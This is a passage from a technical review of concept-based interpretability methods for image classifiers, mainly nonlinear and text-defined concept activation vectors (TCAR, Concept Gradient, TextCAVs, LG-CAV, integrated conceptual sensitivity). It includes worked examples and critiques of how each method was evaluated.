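$$\rho(a)=\frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{i\in C}\kappa(a,a_i)-\frac{1}{n_N}\sum_{j\in N}\kappa(a,a_j)$$

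In the two-cluster example with γ = 1, the density is about 0.48 at each striped cluster and −0.98 at the origin. It is positive wherever a<sub>1</sub> is above 1.17 or below −1.17, so the region has two pieces and contains both clusters. If γ is lowered to 0.1, the boundaries move out to about 7.1 and −7.1, and the region contains neither cluster.

Calculating the density requires comparing each new picture with every example, so Crabbé and van der Schaar define the region with a support vector machine that uses the same kernel. The support vector machine gives each example its own weight and adds an offset. A new picture then has to be compared only with the examples whose weight is not zero.

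The class-level score, called TCAR, is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region:

$$\text{TCAR}_{C,k}=\frac{\text{inputs of class }k\text{ inside the region for }C}{\text{all inputs of class }k}$$

### Overlap and sensitivity

TCAR applies a probe at the chosen layer to the photographs of one class, and the score is the fraction that the probe labels as striped. It doesn't use the gradient of the output or any part of the network after that layer. If nearly all zebra photographs show stripes and the probe is accurate, the score for zebras is close to 1, even if the later layers ignore stripes. TCAR also can't show that a concept makes the network less likely to predict a class. If 80 per cent of the zebra photographs contain grass, grass scores about 0.8 whether it raises the zebra logit, lowers it or has no effect.

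Crabbé and van der Schaar compared their score with TCAV's at the last hidden layer of three networks, which classified handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird photographs. They measured how closely each score followed the share of a class's examples that have the concept, according to human labels.

| Data | Activations at the layer | Correlation, TCAR | Correlation, TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
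| Heartbeats | 32 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 2,048 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

They conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. This is true if "association" means how often they occur together, but counting the human labels would give a perfect correlation without running the network. A sensitivity score need not match how often a concept occurs in a class, because a network may ignore a feature that every zebra has. One of their examples of a TCAV error is a link between American crows and yellow wings. Crows don't have yellow wings, but that doesn't settle how the crow output would respond to yellow.

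The evidence for curved boundaries is better when the regions are judged by accuracy. With 200 examples in each set, the kernel classifiers were more accurate on unseen examples than linear ones, especially in the deeper layers. Deeper layers often have fewer activations, which makes it harder for a flat boundary to separate the examples. The digit network is an extreme case because it had to represent ten digits with five numbers. The benefit can be small in a wide layer. At the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on the birds, kernel classifiers had an average accuracy of 89 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for linear ones.

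The regions need more examples than the 30 to 60 pictures that users often supply for a CAV. For the digits, accuracy stopped improving at about 200 examples per set. For the birds, accuracy in an Inception V3 network was 93 per cent whether or not the kernel's settings were tuned.

The scores were fairly stable when the test images changed. For the digits, the correlation with the human labels was still 0.90 after Crabbé and van der Schaar slightly altered every test image to confuse the network. Replacing the backgrounds of the bird photographs lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.82. Wenkmann and Garreau examined variation from the choice of random examples. A kernel classifier is linear in a larger space that the kernel defines, so its boundary has a normal vector there, whose variation they could measure. As the number of random examples grows, this vector varies less, in broadly the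 same way as an ordinary CAV.

A radial kernel, like the one above, depends only on distances, so rotating the activation space doesn't affect the region. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove this and consider it an important property. But rescaling a single unit, as in the earlier example, changes the distances, so two networks with identical outputs can get different regions.

### A regional version that uses the gradient

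In an appendix, Crabbé and van der Schaar define a sensitivity for regions. They take the gradient of the concept density at the photograph's own activations as a local CAV and use it in place of the fixed one:

$$S(x)=\nabla\rho(f_l(x))\cdot\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$$

If the kernel is the dot product of two activation vectors, the local CAV is the same everywhere and equals the difference of means. With the curved kernel in the two-cluster example, the local CAV points to the right at (2, 0) and to the left at (−2, 0). Each direction agrees with the gradient of the zebra logit at that point, so both sensitivities are positive and stripes would score 1 instead of 0.5.

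But the density is highest near the middle of each cluster and falls off on both sides. At (2.5, 0), the local CAV points left, so the sensitivity is negative, even though moving right would take the picture further from the plain ones and raise the logit. A zebra picture can therefore have a negative sensitivity to stripes just because it lies on the far side of its cluster. Crabbé and van der Schaar's comparisons with TCAV use the overlap score, so they don't show how often this happens in real networks.

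### Concept Gradient

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the idea of sensitivity and replace the linear classifier with a nonlinear function g, which predicts the amount of the concept from the activations. They want to know how fast the logit changes per unit of the concept. For a single concept, their formula is

$$\text{CG}(x)=\frac{\nabla g(a)\cdot\nabla h_{l,k}(a)}{\lVert\nabla g(a)\rVert^2},\qquad a=f_l(x)$$

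The formula comes from the chain rule. For small ε, moving the activations by ε∇g/‖∇g‖² raises g by ε. The logit then changes by the dot product of this step with the logit's gradient, and dividing that change by ε gives CG.

In the two-cluster example, take g = a<sub>1</sub>², which is 4 for striped pictures and 0 for the rest. At (2, 0), the gradient of g is (4, 0) and that of the logit is (1, 0), so CG is 4/16 = 0.25. At (−2, 0), both gradients point the other way, and CG is again 0.25. This is correct because the logit is √g, and the slope of √g at g = 4 is 0.25. At the origin, the gradient of g is zero, so CG is undefined.

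If g is linear, so that g(a) = w · a + b, its gradient is w everywhere and CG equals the ordinary sensitivity divided by the length of w. The signs and the TCAV score stay the same, but the sizes may differ, which can change the ranking of concepts. Bai and colleagues give an example in which the logit is 10a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>, one concept is 100a<sub>1</sub> and the other is a<sub>2</sub>. The ordinary sensitivities are 10 and 1, but the logit rises by 0.1 per unit of the first concept and by 1 per unit of the second. They found that dividing by the length of w made hardly any difference in trained networks.

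Many different steps raise g by the same amount, and the formula uses the shortest one by convention. Adding stripes to a real picture may move the activations differently. In the earlier example with lighting noise, adding stripes moves the activations along (1, 0), while the best concept function is a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>2</sub>. With the logit's gradient of (1, 2), CG is −0.5, although adding stripes raises the logit at a rate of 1. So Concept Gradient can handle a curved concept, but it still uses the direction that best detects stripes, which may differ from the direction in which adding stripes moves the activations.

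### How well does Concept Gradient work?

Bai and colleagues first tested a small network on an artificial problem with two concepts, each a sine function of one input. The output was 0.3633 times one concept plus 0.2271 times the other, so the correct answers were known. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and between 0.035 and 0.066 for CAVs, depending on the layer. Part of this gap may come from a difference in units, since CAV sensitivity is a rate per unit of activation and the correct answer is per unit of concept. Both sine functions increase over the whole range of inputs, so the example tests the size of the effect more than its sign.

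For the main test, they used the same bird photographs, which cover 200 species and 112 attributes. To get g, they copied the species classifier, kept its early layers fixed and retrained the later ones to predict attributes. They then ranked the attributes by importance for each photograph and calculated what share of the bird's labelled attributes were in the top 30. A random ranking would score about 0.27.

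| Network | TCAV | Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

(The introduction to the paper puts the gap between the best results at only 6 per cent, which doesn't match these figures.)

As with TCAR, the method is judged against the attributes the bird has, not the ones that affect the network's output. The way Bai and colleagues labelled the birds may also favour their method. They gave every photograph of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote, so the attributes can be predicted from the species alone. Since g starts as a copy of the species classifier, a step that makes "cardinal" more likely would probably also make "red wings" more likely, whether or not the classifier relies on red wings. This set-up could partly explain the high recall.

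Another test used records of 1,700 heart-attack patients. One network predicted whether a patient would die and others predicted complications, all from the same 112 measurements. Among the complications, a repeat heart attack and chronic heart failure got the highest importance scores, 3.47 and 3.27, and angina got the lowest, −1.40. Bai and colleagues consider this largely consistent with the medical literature. But rupture of the heart muscle, which is usually fatal according to the source they cite, scored lower (1.62) than atrial fibrillation (2.29), which raises the risk of death by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9. They don't report scores from linear CAVs for comparison.

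Concept Gradient can also analyse several concepts together. Each score then gives the effect of one concept while the others stay fixed. For example, if the logit is a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> and the concepts are a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>1</sub> + 0.1a<sub>2</sub>, separate analysis gives scores of 1 and about 1.09, while joint analysis gives −9 and 10. The joint scores are correct if one concept can change without the other, but that is hardly realistic for two concepts that are almost the same. On the birds, joint analysis found only 31 per cent of the labelled attributes, little better than chance. Bai and colleagues recommend analysing each concept separately.

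The method takes more computation than fitting a CAV because it involves training part of a neural network, and Bai and colleagues warn that g will overfit if there are too few examples. To choose a layer, they first retrain only the last layer, then unfreeze earlier ones one at a time until accuracy on unseen pictures stops rising. However, the gradient of g varied more across five random seeds when they retrained more layers.

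### Concept boundary vectors

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) stays closer to the usual CAV. Its method still produces a single direction but derives it from the shape of the boundary between two concepts.

1. For each activation vector of one concept, find the nearest one of the other concept, and repeat this in the opposite direction. Use the results to form pairs that face each other across the boundary.
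2. Subtract one member of each pair from the other and scale the difference to length one. These vectors are the boundary normals.
3. Find the vector that is most similar to all the normals on average.

In step 3, the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to the normals is their mean, scaled to length one. Walker instead takes 10,000 small optimisation steps towards it, using a slightly different loss.

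In the two-cluster example, the normals are (1, 0) on one side and (−1, 0) on the other. Their mean is zero, so the method doesn't solve the problem. Walker explicitly assumes that the concepts are linearly separable. The method may help when the boundary is bumpy but faces roughly the same way throughout.

Walker tested the boundary vector on a small network for handwritten digits, treating each digit as a concept and computing a vector for every change from one digit to another. In almost all cases, the boundary vector raised the target digit's logit more than an ordinary relative CAV did, and it also suppressed the original digit more. The formula for this influence doesn't scale the vectors to equal length, so a longer vector has more influence. A larger effect also doesn't generally mean a better concept vector, because among vectors of length one, the logit's own gradient has the largest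 effect whatever the concept is.

Another test checked whether the vector from 3 to 2 plus the vector from 2 to 1 resembles the vector from 3 to 1. Boundary vectors passed more often than CAVs from a classifier. Unscaled differences of means would pass every time, because the mean for 2 cancels out, so they would have been a useful comparison.

The search for pairs makes the method slower than an ordinary CAV because the search time grows with the square of the number of examples. The search can also find few pairs. In a vision transformer, Walker found fewer pairs in later layers and warns that the vector may overfit to the few that remain. Even so, the vector's effects were usually more consistent across layers than those of ordinary CAVs.

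### How flexible should the concept classifier be?

The main objection to nonlinear methods is that a flexible classifier can work out a concept that the network itself doesn't represent. In the extreme case, a large network could learn to detect stripes directly from the pixels, which would show only that the image contains the information. A linear classifier can compute much less on its own, so its success is usually better evidence that the layer already represents the concept in a simple form.

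In the digit experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar define the concept "loop" by digit, so that every 8 counts as having one. If the activations form ten separate clusters, one per digit, a kernel classifier can detect loops by learning which clusters to include. It could learn any of the 1,022 groups that contain some but not all of the ten digits, and most of those groups are meaningless. The paper's significance test wouldn't distinguish loops from a meaningless group, because it compares each classifier with others trained on shuffled labels, and a classifier for a meaningless group would also beat those easily. A better comparison would be with classifiers for random groups of digits.

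Their cancer example has a similar weakness. They trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. Using its last hidden layer, they could identify each of the five grades that doctors use with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy, and they conclude that the network had rediscovered the grading system. But two of the network's inputs were scores that determine a patient's grade, so the classifier may have recovered the grade from traces of those scores without the network ever using the grade itself. The classifiers here were linear, so requiring a flat boundary doesn't prevent the problem. It wouldn't prevent it for the birds either, since in a layer with 2,048 activations a flat boundary can normally separate the centres of 200 species however they are grouped.

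The reply to the objection is that the network itself is nonlinear. In the two-cluster example, the next layer needs only two units to use a concept that no linear classifier can detect, so insisting on linear classifiers would miss a real influence. This reply is more convincing for early layers, because the many nonlinear layers that follow could use a curved concept. After the last hidden layer there is usually only a linear map to the logits, so the network can't use a curved region there in the way the kernel classifier does. The stripes may have had an influence earlier, by helping to determine where the zebras' activations lie, but TCAR at the last layer can't show this.

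Concept Gradient partly meets the objection because it includes the gradient of the logit, so a concept that is merely detectable doesn't automatically get a high score. But the examples fix only the values of g at certain points, not its slope in every direction. In the two-cluster example, all the pictures have a<sub>2</sub> = 0, so a<sub>1</sub>² and a<sub>1</sub>² + 5a<sub>2</sub> fit them equally well, and both would be perfectly accurate on new pictures of the same kind. Yet if the logit at (2, 0) has a gradient of (1, −1), the first function gives a CG of 0.25 and the second gives −0.02.

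Bai and colleagues' tests suggest that this matters in practice. Measuring from the pixels, the method found 87 to 95 per cent of the birds' attributes when g had the same architecture as the network under study, and 49 to 62 per cent when g had a different one. The starting weights mattered too. For Inception V3, the share was 87 per cent when g started from the species classifier and 58 per cent when it started from a general image classifier, although g predicted the attributes with 97 and 92 per cent accuracy respectively. The network under study was the same each time, so much of the importance score depended on how the researchers had built g. They recommend starting from a copy of the network, which keeps g close to features the network already has but doesn't guarantee that the network uses them for the concept.

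It therefore makes sense to start with a linear classifier and switch to a nonlinear one only if it is clearly more accurate on unseen pictures. In that case, plotting or clustering the concept set's activations may show why. If the striped pictures form separate groups, such as fabrics and animals, the user can compute an ordinary CAV for each group and apply it to the class photographs nearest to that group. In the two-cluster example, the CAV is (1, 0) for half of the zebras and (−1, 0) for the other half, and every sensitivity is positive.

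## Can a concept be defined in words instead of examples?

Each new concept needs its own set of examples, a few dozen for an ordinary CAV and sometimes a couple of hundred for a kernel classifier. Testing 5,000 concepts with 30 pictures each would require 150,000 pictures, and an expert would have to label them if they were medical images. *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (2023) gives the work of collecting examples, and the bias that hand-picked examples can introduce, as reasons to define concepts in words.

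Defining a concept in words requires turning a word such as "striped" into a direction in the network's activation space. The usual tool is CLIP, a vision-language model with one encoder for images and another for text. Both encoders output embeddings, which are lists of numbers of the same length. Training moved each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. The cosine similarity between a picture and the phrase "something striped" therefore tends to be higher if the picture shows stripes. But the classifier under test has its own activation space, with different axes and usually a different number of them, so CLIP's embedding of "striped" can't be used there without a mapping between the two spaces.

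### Text2Concept: moving the pictures into CLIP's space

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Concept*, connect them with a single linear map.

1. Run a large collection of pictures through both the classifier and CLIP's image encoder. Each picture x gives activations f(x) and an embedding z(x). The pictures need no labels.
2. Find the matrix W and offset b that best predict the embedding from the activations:

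$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\lVert W^{\top}f(x_i)+b-z(x_i)\bigr\rVert^2$$

3. Put the phrase into several templates, such as "a photo of the small …", embed each version with CLIP's text encoder, and average the results to get t.
4. For any picture, compute the cosine similarity between W<sup>⊤</sup>f(x) + b and t.

For "striped", the output is one similarity per picture, so a user can sort a collection from most to least striped according to the classifier's activations. After fitting the map once, the user can try any phrase.

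The longer version of the paper, *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023), reports that linear maps between pairs of networks often explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in the target network's activations. Moayeri and colleagues fitted the maps on ImageNet's training pictures, although in one test about a fifth of them were enough.

They then checked whether networks trained only on ImageNet could sort pictures into categories given as phrases. On a task with 17 broad animal categories, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85 per cent accuracy. Results for textures and shapes were also far above chance, but most networks barely beat guessing on handwritten or photographed digits. Most networks did better than CLIP itself on colours, though that test used just eleven pictures, each a patch of a single colour. On photographs labelled with 28 attributes,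 the overall score was 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Parts of objects were the most reliable attributes and colours the least.

A model that classified those photographs using only their 28 similarities was 93.8 per cent accurate, compared with 94.5 per cent for one that used the human labels. The study of post-hoc bottleneck models found that random concept vectors can also support accurate classification, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks.

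Like any probe, Text2Concept doesn't show whether the zebra logit responds to stripes.

### TextCAVs: moving the phrase into the classifier's space

To compute a sensitivity, the direction has to be in the classifier's own space. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, therefore train a map h from CLIP's embeddings to the classifier's activations, along with a second map g in the opposite direction. Writing a for a picture's activations and z for its CLIP embedding, the first loss is

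$$\mathcal L_{\text{mse}}=\lVert h(z)-a\rVert^2+\lVert g(a)-z\rVert^2$$

A phrase has an embedding t in CLIP but no activations in the classifier, so it can't appear in this loss. The second loss requires pictures and phrases to return to where they started after passing through both maps:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cyc}}=\lVert h(g(a))-a\rVert+\lVert g(h(z))-z\rVert+\lVert g(h(t))-t\rVert$$

After training, the CAV for "striped" is v = h(t). Nicolson and colleagues use the last hidden layer, so the sensitivity is the single number w · v, where w is the gradient of the zebra logit. They rank phrases by the size of this number, which the user can calculate without pictures of stripes or zebras.

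The direction of the map matters. Text2Concept also contains a direction in the classifier's space, because

$$(W^{\top}a+b)\cdot t=a\cdot(Wt)+b\cdot t$$

so Wt acts like the weights of a probe. In the earlier example with lighting noise, if CLIP's embedding records only the stripes, the best map from the activations to CLIP gives the direction (1, −1), as a classifier does. The best map from CLIP to the activations gives (1, 0), as PatternCAV does.

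The map from CLIP is harder to learn, however. Moayeri and colleagues found it less effective, possibly because CLIP's embeddings are shorter than most networks' activation lists. The version of CLIP in both papers produces 512 numbers, and ResNet-50's last hidden layer has 2,048. A linear map from CLIP's embeddings to that layer can't reach most of the larger space, so some directions that matter to the classifier may not correspond to any phrase.

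Nicolson and colleagues first tried their method on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using a language model to suggest phrases. The top phrases for "bullfrog" included "green frog" and "boreal toad", and those for "cellphone" included "mp3 player" and "phone case". All are related to the class, but most name similar things. We would expect any accurate classifier to respond to those, so we learn little from the lists about which object parts or backgrounds the ResNet-50 uses.

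Their test with chest X-rays is much more informative. They trained one network on the ordinary data and another on data that excluded every patient with a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. The second network could therefore learn to detect devices instead of collapsed lungs. They used 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports as the phrases and replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a version for medical images. The table shows what share of the 50 highest-ranked sentences related to each finding.

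| Finding | Ordinary training data | Biased training data |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For collapsed lung, 44 of the biased network's top 50 sentences mentioned devices, compared with 13 of the ordinary network's. Only this finding, which the researchers had tampered with, showed a large change. This is good evidence that TextCAVs can detect a strong shortcut, particularly when a comparison network is available.

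The 13 sentences in the ordinary network are harder to interpret. The network may rely on devices to some extent, since patients with collapsed lungs often have them. Alternatively, the map may be inaccurate or the gradient may be noisy. Nicolson and colleagues list these kinds of explanation but can't tell which is right.

A comparison network also helped the TextCAVs entry in a 2024 competition to find trojans, which are hidden responses to a trigger that the organisers had planted in image classifiers. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), the entry ranked phrases by the difference in sensitivity between the tampered network and the original. It came third, and Nicolson and colleagues report that they identified all four secret trojans.

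### LG-CAV: copying CLIP's similarities

Both methods so far use one map for all phrases. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, instead train a separate vector for each phrase. They calculate CLIP's similarity between "striped" and each picture in a pool R, then look for a vector v in the classifier's space that gives the same pictures the same similarities:

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\bigl(\cos(v,f(x))-\cos(t,z(x))\bigr)^2$$

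In the main tests, the pool consists of the 500 pictures with the highest CLIP similarity to the phrase and the 500 with the lowest. Nobody has to label them, and the similarities contain more detail than a label, since a zebra and a faintly striped sofa get different targets. The output for "striped" is an ordinary CAV, which the user can use in the usual TCAV calculation.

Cosine similarities in CLIP and in the classifier have different typical values, which makes the raw targets misleading. Huang and colleagues correct for this by matching the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the two sets:

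$$s'=\frac{s-\mu_{\text{CLIP}}}{\sigma_{\text{CLIP}}}\,\sigma_{\text{classifier}}+\mu_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose CLIP's similarities to "striped" have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.04, while those in the classifier have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A picture with a CLIP similarity of 0.28 is two standard deviations above the mean, so its new target is 0.7. The full method also averages several wordings of the phrase and gives more weight to pictures whose similarity to known examples of the concept varies little.

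Huang and colleagues tested 468 concepts from Broden on nine networks, with only ten positive and ten negative pictures per concept. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the remaining pictures for three of the networks.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer (ViT-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CAV | 68.92 | 71.34 | 65.35 |
| Text2Concept | 70.04 | 72.40 | 67.22 |
| LG-CAV, raw similarities | 67.23 | 67.52 | 63.16 |
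| LG-CAV, rescaled | 74.89 | 74.19 | 68.99 |
| LG-CAV, full method | 77.45 | 76.48 | 70.52 |

CLIP's similarities improved the CAVs' accuracy by several points after rescaling, but made the CAVs worse without it. These LG-CAVs were also trained on the twenty labelled pictures, so the table shows that words can supplement a small concept set, but not that they can replace one.

Another test used no labelled pictures. CLIP selected the 50 test pictures that best matched each phrase, and 73 to 86 per cent of these were among the 100 that the LG-CAV ranked highest, compared with about 5 per cent for a random vector. Since CLIP supplied both the training targets and the correct answers, the test measures how well the vector imitates CLIP. An LG-CAV that confused stripes with zebras would still score well if CLIP confused them too.

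*CE-FAM* (2025) combines the two approaches. It learns a map from the classifier's activations to CLIP's image embeddings, as Text2Concept does, and has an optional second loss that matches CLIP's similarities for a fixed list of phrases. The method performed well without the second loss, which suggests that training for each phrase matters less when the general map is good.

### The gap between image and text embeddings

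CLIP's training places a picture closer to its own caption than to other captions, but this doesn't require pictures and captions to occupy the same region. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites evidence that they lie on two separate cones. This separation is called the modality gap.

The gap is a problem for TextCAVs because h learns to predict activations from image embeddings but is then applied to a text embedding, which may be unlike them. The cycle loss includes text, but it only ensures that g can recover the phrase from h(t). The vector h(t) could satisfy this without pointing in the direction that represents stripes in the classifier.

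The gap can also change the signs of sensitivities. Suppose every text embedding is the sum of a component m that all phrases share and a component d that is specific to the phrase. If h has matrix H and offset c, the sensitivity is

$$w\cdot h(m+d)=w\cdot(Hm+c)+w\cdot Hd$$

The first term is the same for every phrase. If it is 1.8 for the zebra logit, and the second term is 0.3 for "striped" and −0.3 for "wooden", the sensitivities are 2.1 and 1.5. Both are positive, although "wooden" is below average. The ranking is still right unless someone rescales the vectors, but a TCAV score that counts signs would be wrong.

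The 2026 paper on abductive explanations remedies this by subtracting the average text embedding from each phrase's embedding and the average image embedding from each picture's. Its text average comes from about 13,000 words that are common in captions. In the example, with an average sensitivity of 1.8, this leaves 0.3 and −0.3.

### Do words and pictures align inside a single model?

Some newer models process pictures and text in the same layers, so words might give usable directions without an extra map. Earlier work found that representations of pictures and text align only in the middle and later layers. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) challenges this with a test on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers.

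Wybitul and colleagues took the activations for a word at one layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words to get a direction for the word. They then started from a grey image and adjusted its pixels until its activations at that layer pointed in the same direction. Finally, they showed the picture to another model, GPT-5, and asked it to name, for example, the animal in it. If GPT-5 recognises a picture made from the word alone, the direction for the word must contain visual information.

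At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the pictures for animals, about half of those for activities and 70 per cent of those for seasons. The question named the category, so guessing among the four seasons would give about 25 per cent. When the question did not name the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. It could not recognise pictures for famous people and nationalities at any layer, or those for most other categories at layers 15 and 20. A second model, InternVL 3 8B, had no such drop for animals.

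The method can demonstrate alignment but can't rule it out, since the search for a picture may fail. The results make it plausible that a CAV from words could apply to pictures in such a model, at some layers and for concepts that are easy to draw. They don't show that the model's output would respond correctly to changes along that CAV. Many of the pictures contained the written word instead of the thing it names, so a CAV for "zebra" may respond to the word as well as to the animal. The results also don't support the maps in TextCAVs, which connect two separately trained models.

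### Phrases and subjects that CLIP handles badly

Moayeri and colleagues report that negation often has little effect on CLIP's text embeddings, and that some words in a long phrase count far more than others. To find an orange cat that isn't indoors, they embed "cat", "orange" and "indoors" separately, then require high similarity to the first two and low similarity to the third. A user who wants to test "striped but not a zebra" should likewise embed "striped" and "zebra" separately.

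Huang and colleagues used negation when they retrained classifiers' last layers with LG-CAVs. They described each ImageNet class k as "a photo of class k, not k′", where k′ was the class most often confused with k. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 69.76 to 70.26 per cent. This small gain doesn't show that the vectors had the intended meaning, because a vector may point towards both classes if "not" has little effect.

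A more basic problem is that text embeddings may not usefully distinguish rare concepts. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of CLIP's training, all concepts that never occur in a caption end up with the same text embedding. Any method in this section would then give them the same direction. CLIP's actual text encoder builds embeddings from parts of words, so two rare terms will get different embeddings, but the difference may not correspond to anything visible.

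This particularly affects specialist subjects, where labelled pictures are most expensive and defining a concept in words would save the most work. The chest X-ray test was possible because BiomedCLIP existed and hospital records supplied 368,945 training images with reports. A factory that wants to test a classifier for defects in its own product may have neither a comparable model nor a large set of images with written descriptions.

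### Explaining CLIP instead of the classifier

A CAV's failure to separate held-out pictures is a warning sign that the concept set may be poor. The map h, however, returns a vector for any phrase, even if the classifier ignores the concept that the phrase describes.

Suppose CLIP places "striped" at (0.8, 0.6), where the first axis measures stripes and the second measures how much a picture resembles a zebra. The classifier doesn't represent stripes, so h sends the first axis to zero. It sends the second to the classifier's zebra direction u, so the TextCAV for "striped" is 0.6u. The zebra logit rises along this vector, and the user wrongly concludes that the classifier relies on stripes, when the association between stripes and zebras came entirely from CLIP.

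This kind of error can raise some of the scores used as evidence for LG-CAVs. Huang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each CAV and the gradient of a related class. In ResNet-18, it averaged 0.06 for ordinary CAVs and 0.25 for LG-CAVs. They also report that the TCAV score rose from 76 to 96 per cent. But a language model chose the related pairs by comparing the names of concepts and classes, so higher values show closer agreement with what the words suggest, whether or not the classifier depends on the concept. The vectors also depend on the helper. Replacing CLIP with a variant called EVA-CLIP raised concept accuracy in ResNet-18 from 77.45 to 79.90 per cent, although the classifier was the same.

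Comparing two classifiers with the same helper, as in the X-ray test, removes much of this problem, because associations that come from the helper should affect both. With only one classifier, the user can repeat the test with a different helper and check the vector on a few dozen real pictures, including striped things that aren't zebras. This brings back some of the work of collecting pictures, but only for the few phrases that seem important.

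Researchers can also work backwards and put an existing direction into words. Moayeri and colleagues did this for the weights of ImageNet classes, and people judged the resulting word relevant to the class in 92 to 95 per cent of cases. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (2024) does the same for CAVs, with an adjustment for early layers, where each unit responds to only a small part of the picture. However, naming a TextCAV with the same CLIP model that produced it would be circular.

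*Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models* instead proposes using a text-to-image generator to produce pictures of the concept, then training an ordinary CAV on them. Because of the generator's learned associations, a prompt for stripes may produce mostly zebras, but the user can see this in the pictures and also request striped shirts, awnings and fish.

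## Where in a single input does a concept matter?

A TCAV score describes a whole class. A score of 0.9 for stripes doesn't show for which zebra photographs the network's response to stripes is positive, or which part of each photograph it treats as striped. These details matter most when a prediction is wrong. If a network labels a photograph of an ox "Dalmatian", one has to examine that photograph to find out why, because an average over photographs of Dalmatians may not apply to it.

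Conceptual sensitivity gives a number for each photograph, but it explains a single prediction poorly. It measures only how the logit responds to a small step towards the concept, so a plain horse can have a higher sensitivity to stripes than a zebra whose logit has levelled off. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) add in *Best of both worlds* that a high sensitivity could correspond to raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

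### Adding up the effect along a path

Schrouff and colleagues adapt integrated gradients, a heatmap method that averages gradients along a straight path from an uninformative input, such as a black image, to the real one. If a is the photograph's activations and a′ the baseline's, their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

$$\text{ICS}=\bigl((a-a')\cdot v\bigr)\int_0^1 \nabla h_k\bigl(a'+s(a-a')\bigr)\cdot v\;ds$$

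The first factor is how much more of the concept the photograph contains than the baseline. The integral is the average slope along the CAV over the whole path. For example, the earlier logit rises by 3 per unit of stripes up to t = 2 and is flat beyond that, so a zebra at t = 4 has a sensitivity of zero. Starting from a baseline without stripes, the average slope is 1.5, so ICS is 4 × 1.5 = 6, the amount the logit would fall if the stripes disappeared.

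The result depends on the baseline. Schrouff and colleagues tried all-black and all-white images, a point where the prediction is neutral, and the photograph's activations with some of the concept removed, a′ = a − λv. With the last baseline, the integral equals h<sub>k</sub>(a) − h<sub>k</sub>(a − λv). Pfau and colleagues take the same finite step in RCAV, but in the opposite direction.

The neutral baseline has an awkward consequence. For the last layer of a network with two classes, weights w and predicted probability p, the formula becomes

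$$\text{ICS}=\left(\frac{v\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)^2(p-0.5)$$

The squared factor is the same for every photograph. If stripes score four times as high as horse shape in one zebra photograph, they do so in every zebra photograph, so the scores can't show that different concepts mattered in different photographs. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept that lowers the output gets a positive score whenever p is above 0.5. With a fixed baseline such as a white image, the ranking of concepts can vary between photographs, because photographs differ from the baseline by different amounts of each concept.

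To test the method, Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Colour was unrelated to orientation, but TCAV still gave a significant result for colour at two of three layers. Goyal and colleagues had found no such false positive with balanced colours. ICS was close to zero for colour and about 0.5 or −0.5 for orientation, depending on whether the bar was horizontal or vertical.

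But ICS depends on good CAVs. When the number of concept pictures per activation fell from 30 to 0.1, the score gap between a network that relied on the concept and one that didn't shrank from 45 to 15 percentage points. An ordinary CAV from 60 pictures and 100,352 activations has only about 0.0006 pictures per activation, so a low ICS may reflect a poor CAV rather than an unimportant concept. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the pictures helped in most layers.

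They also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". People without explanations were right 69 per cent of the time, people with class-level scores 65 per cent, and people who also had each picture's ICS scores 82 per cent. This is the clearest evidence that class-level scores help little with individual pictures. It is weaker evidence that ICS helps people understand the network, because ICS scores are calculated from the prediction that participants had to guess. For example, every concept scored zero for a cross between a donkey and a zebra, which the network didn't label "zebra". For pictures that the network got wrong, accuracy rose only from 68 to 74 per cent, which wasn't significant.

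ICS estimates a concept's effect on the output for one photograph, but it is a single number and doesn't show where in the photograph the concept is.

### Hiding parts of the picture

*CAVLI* (Shukla, Bharati and Turk, 2023) finds where a concept matters in an image by combining CAVs with LIME, a method that explains a prediction by masking patches of the input.

1. Divide the photograph into segments of similar colour and make many copies with random segments hidden.
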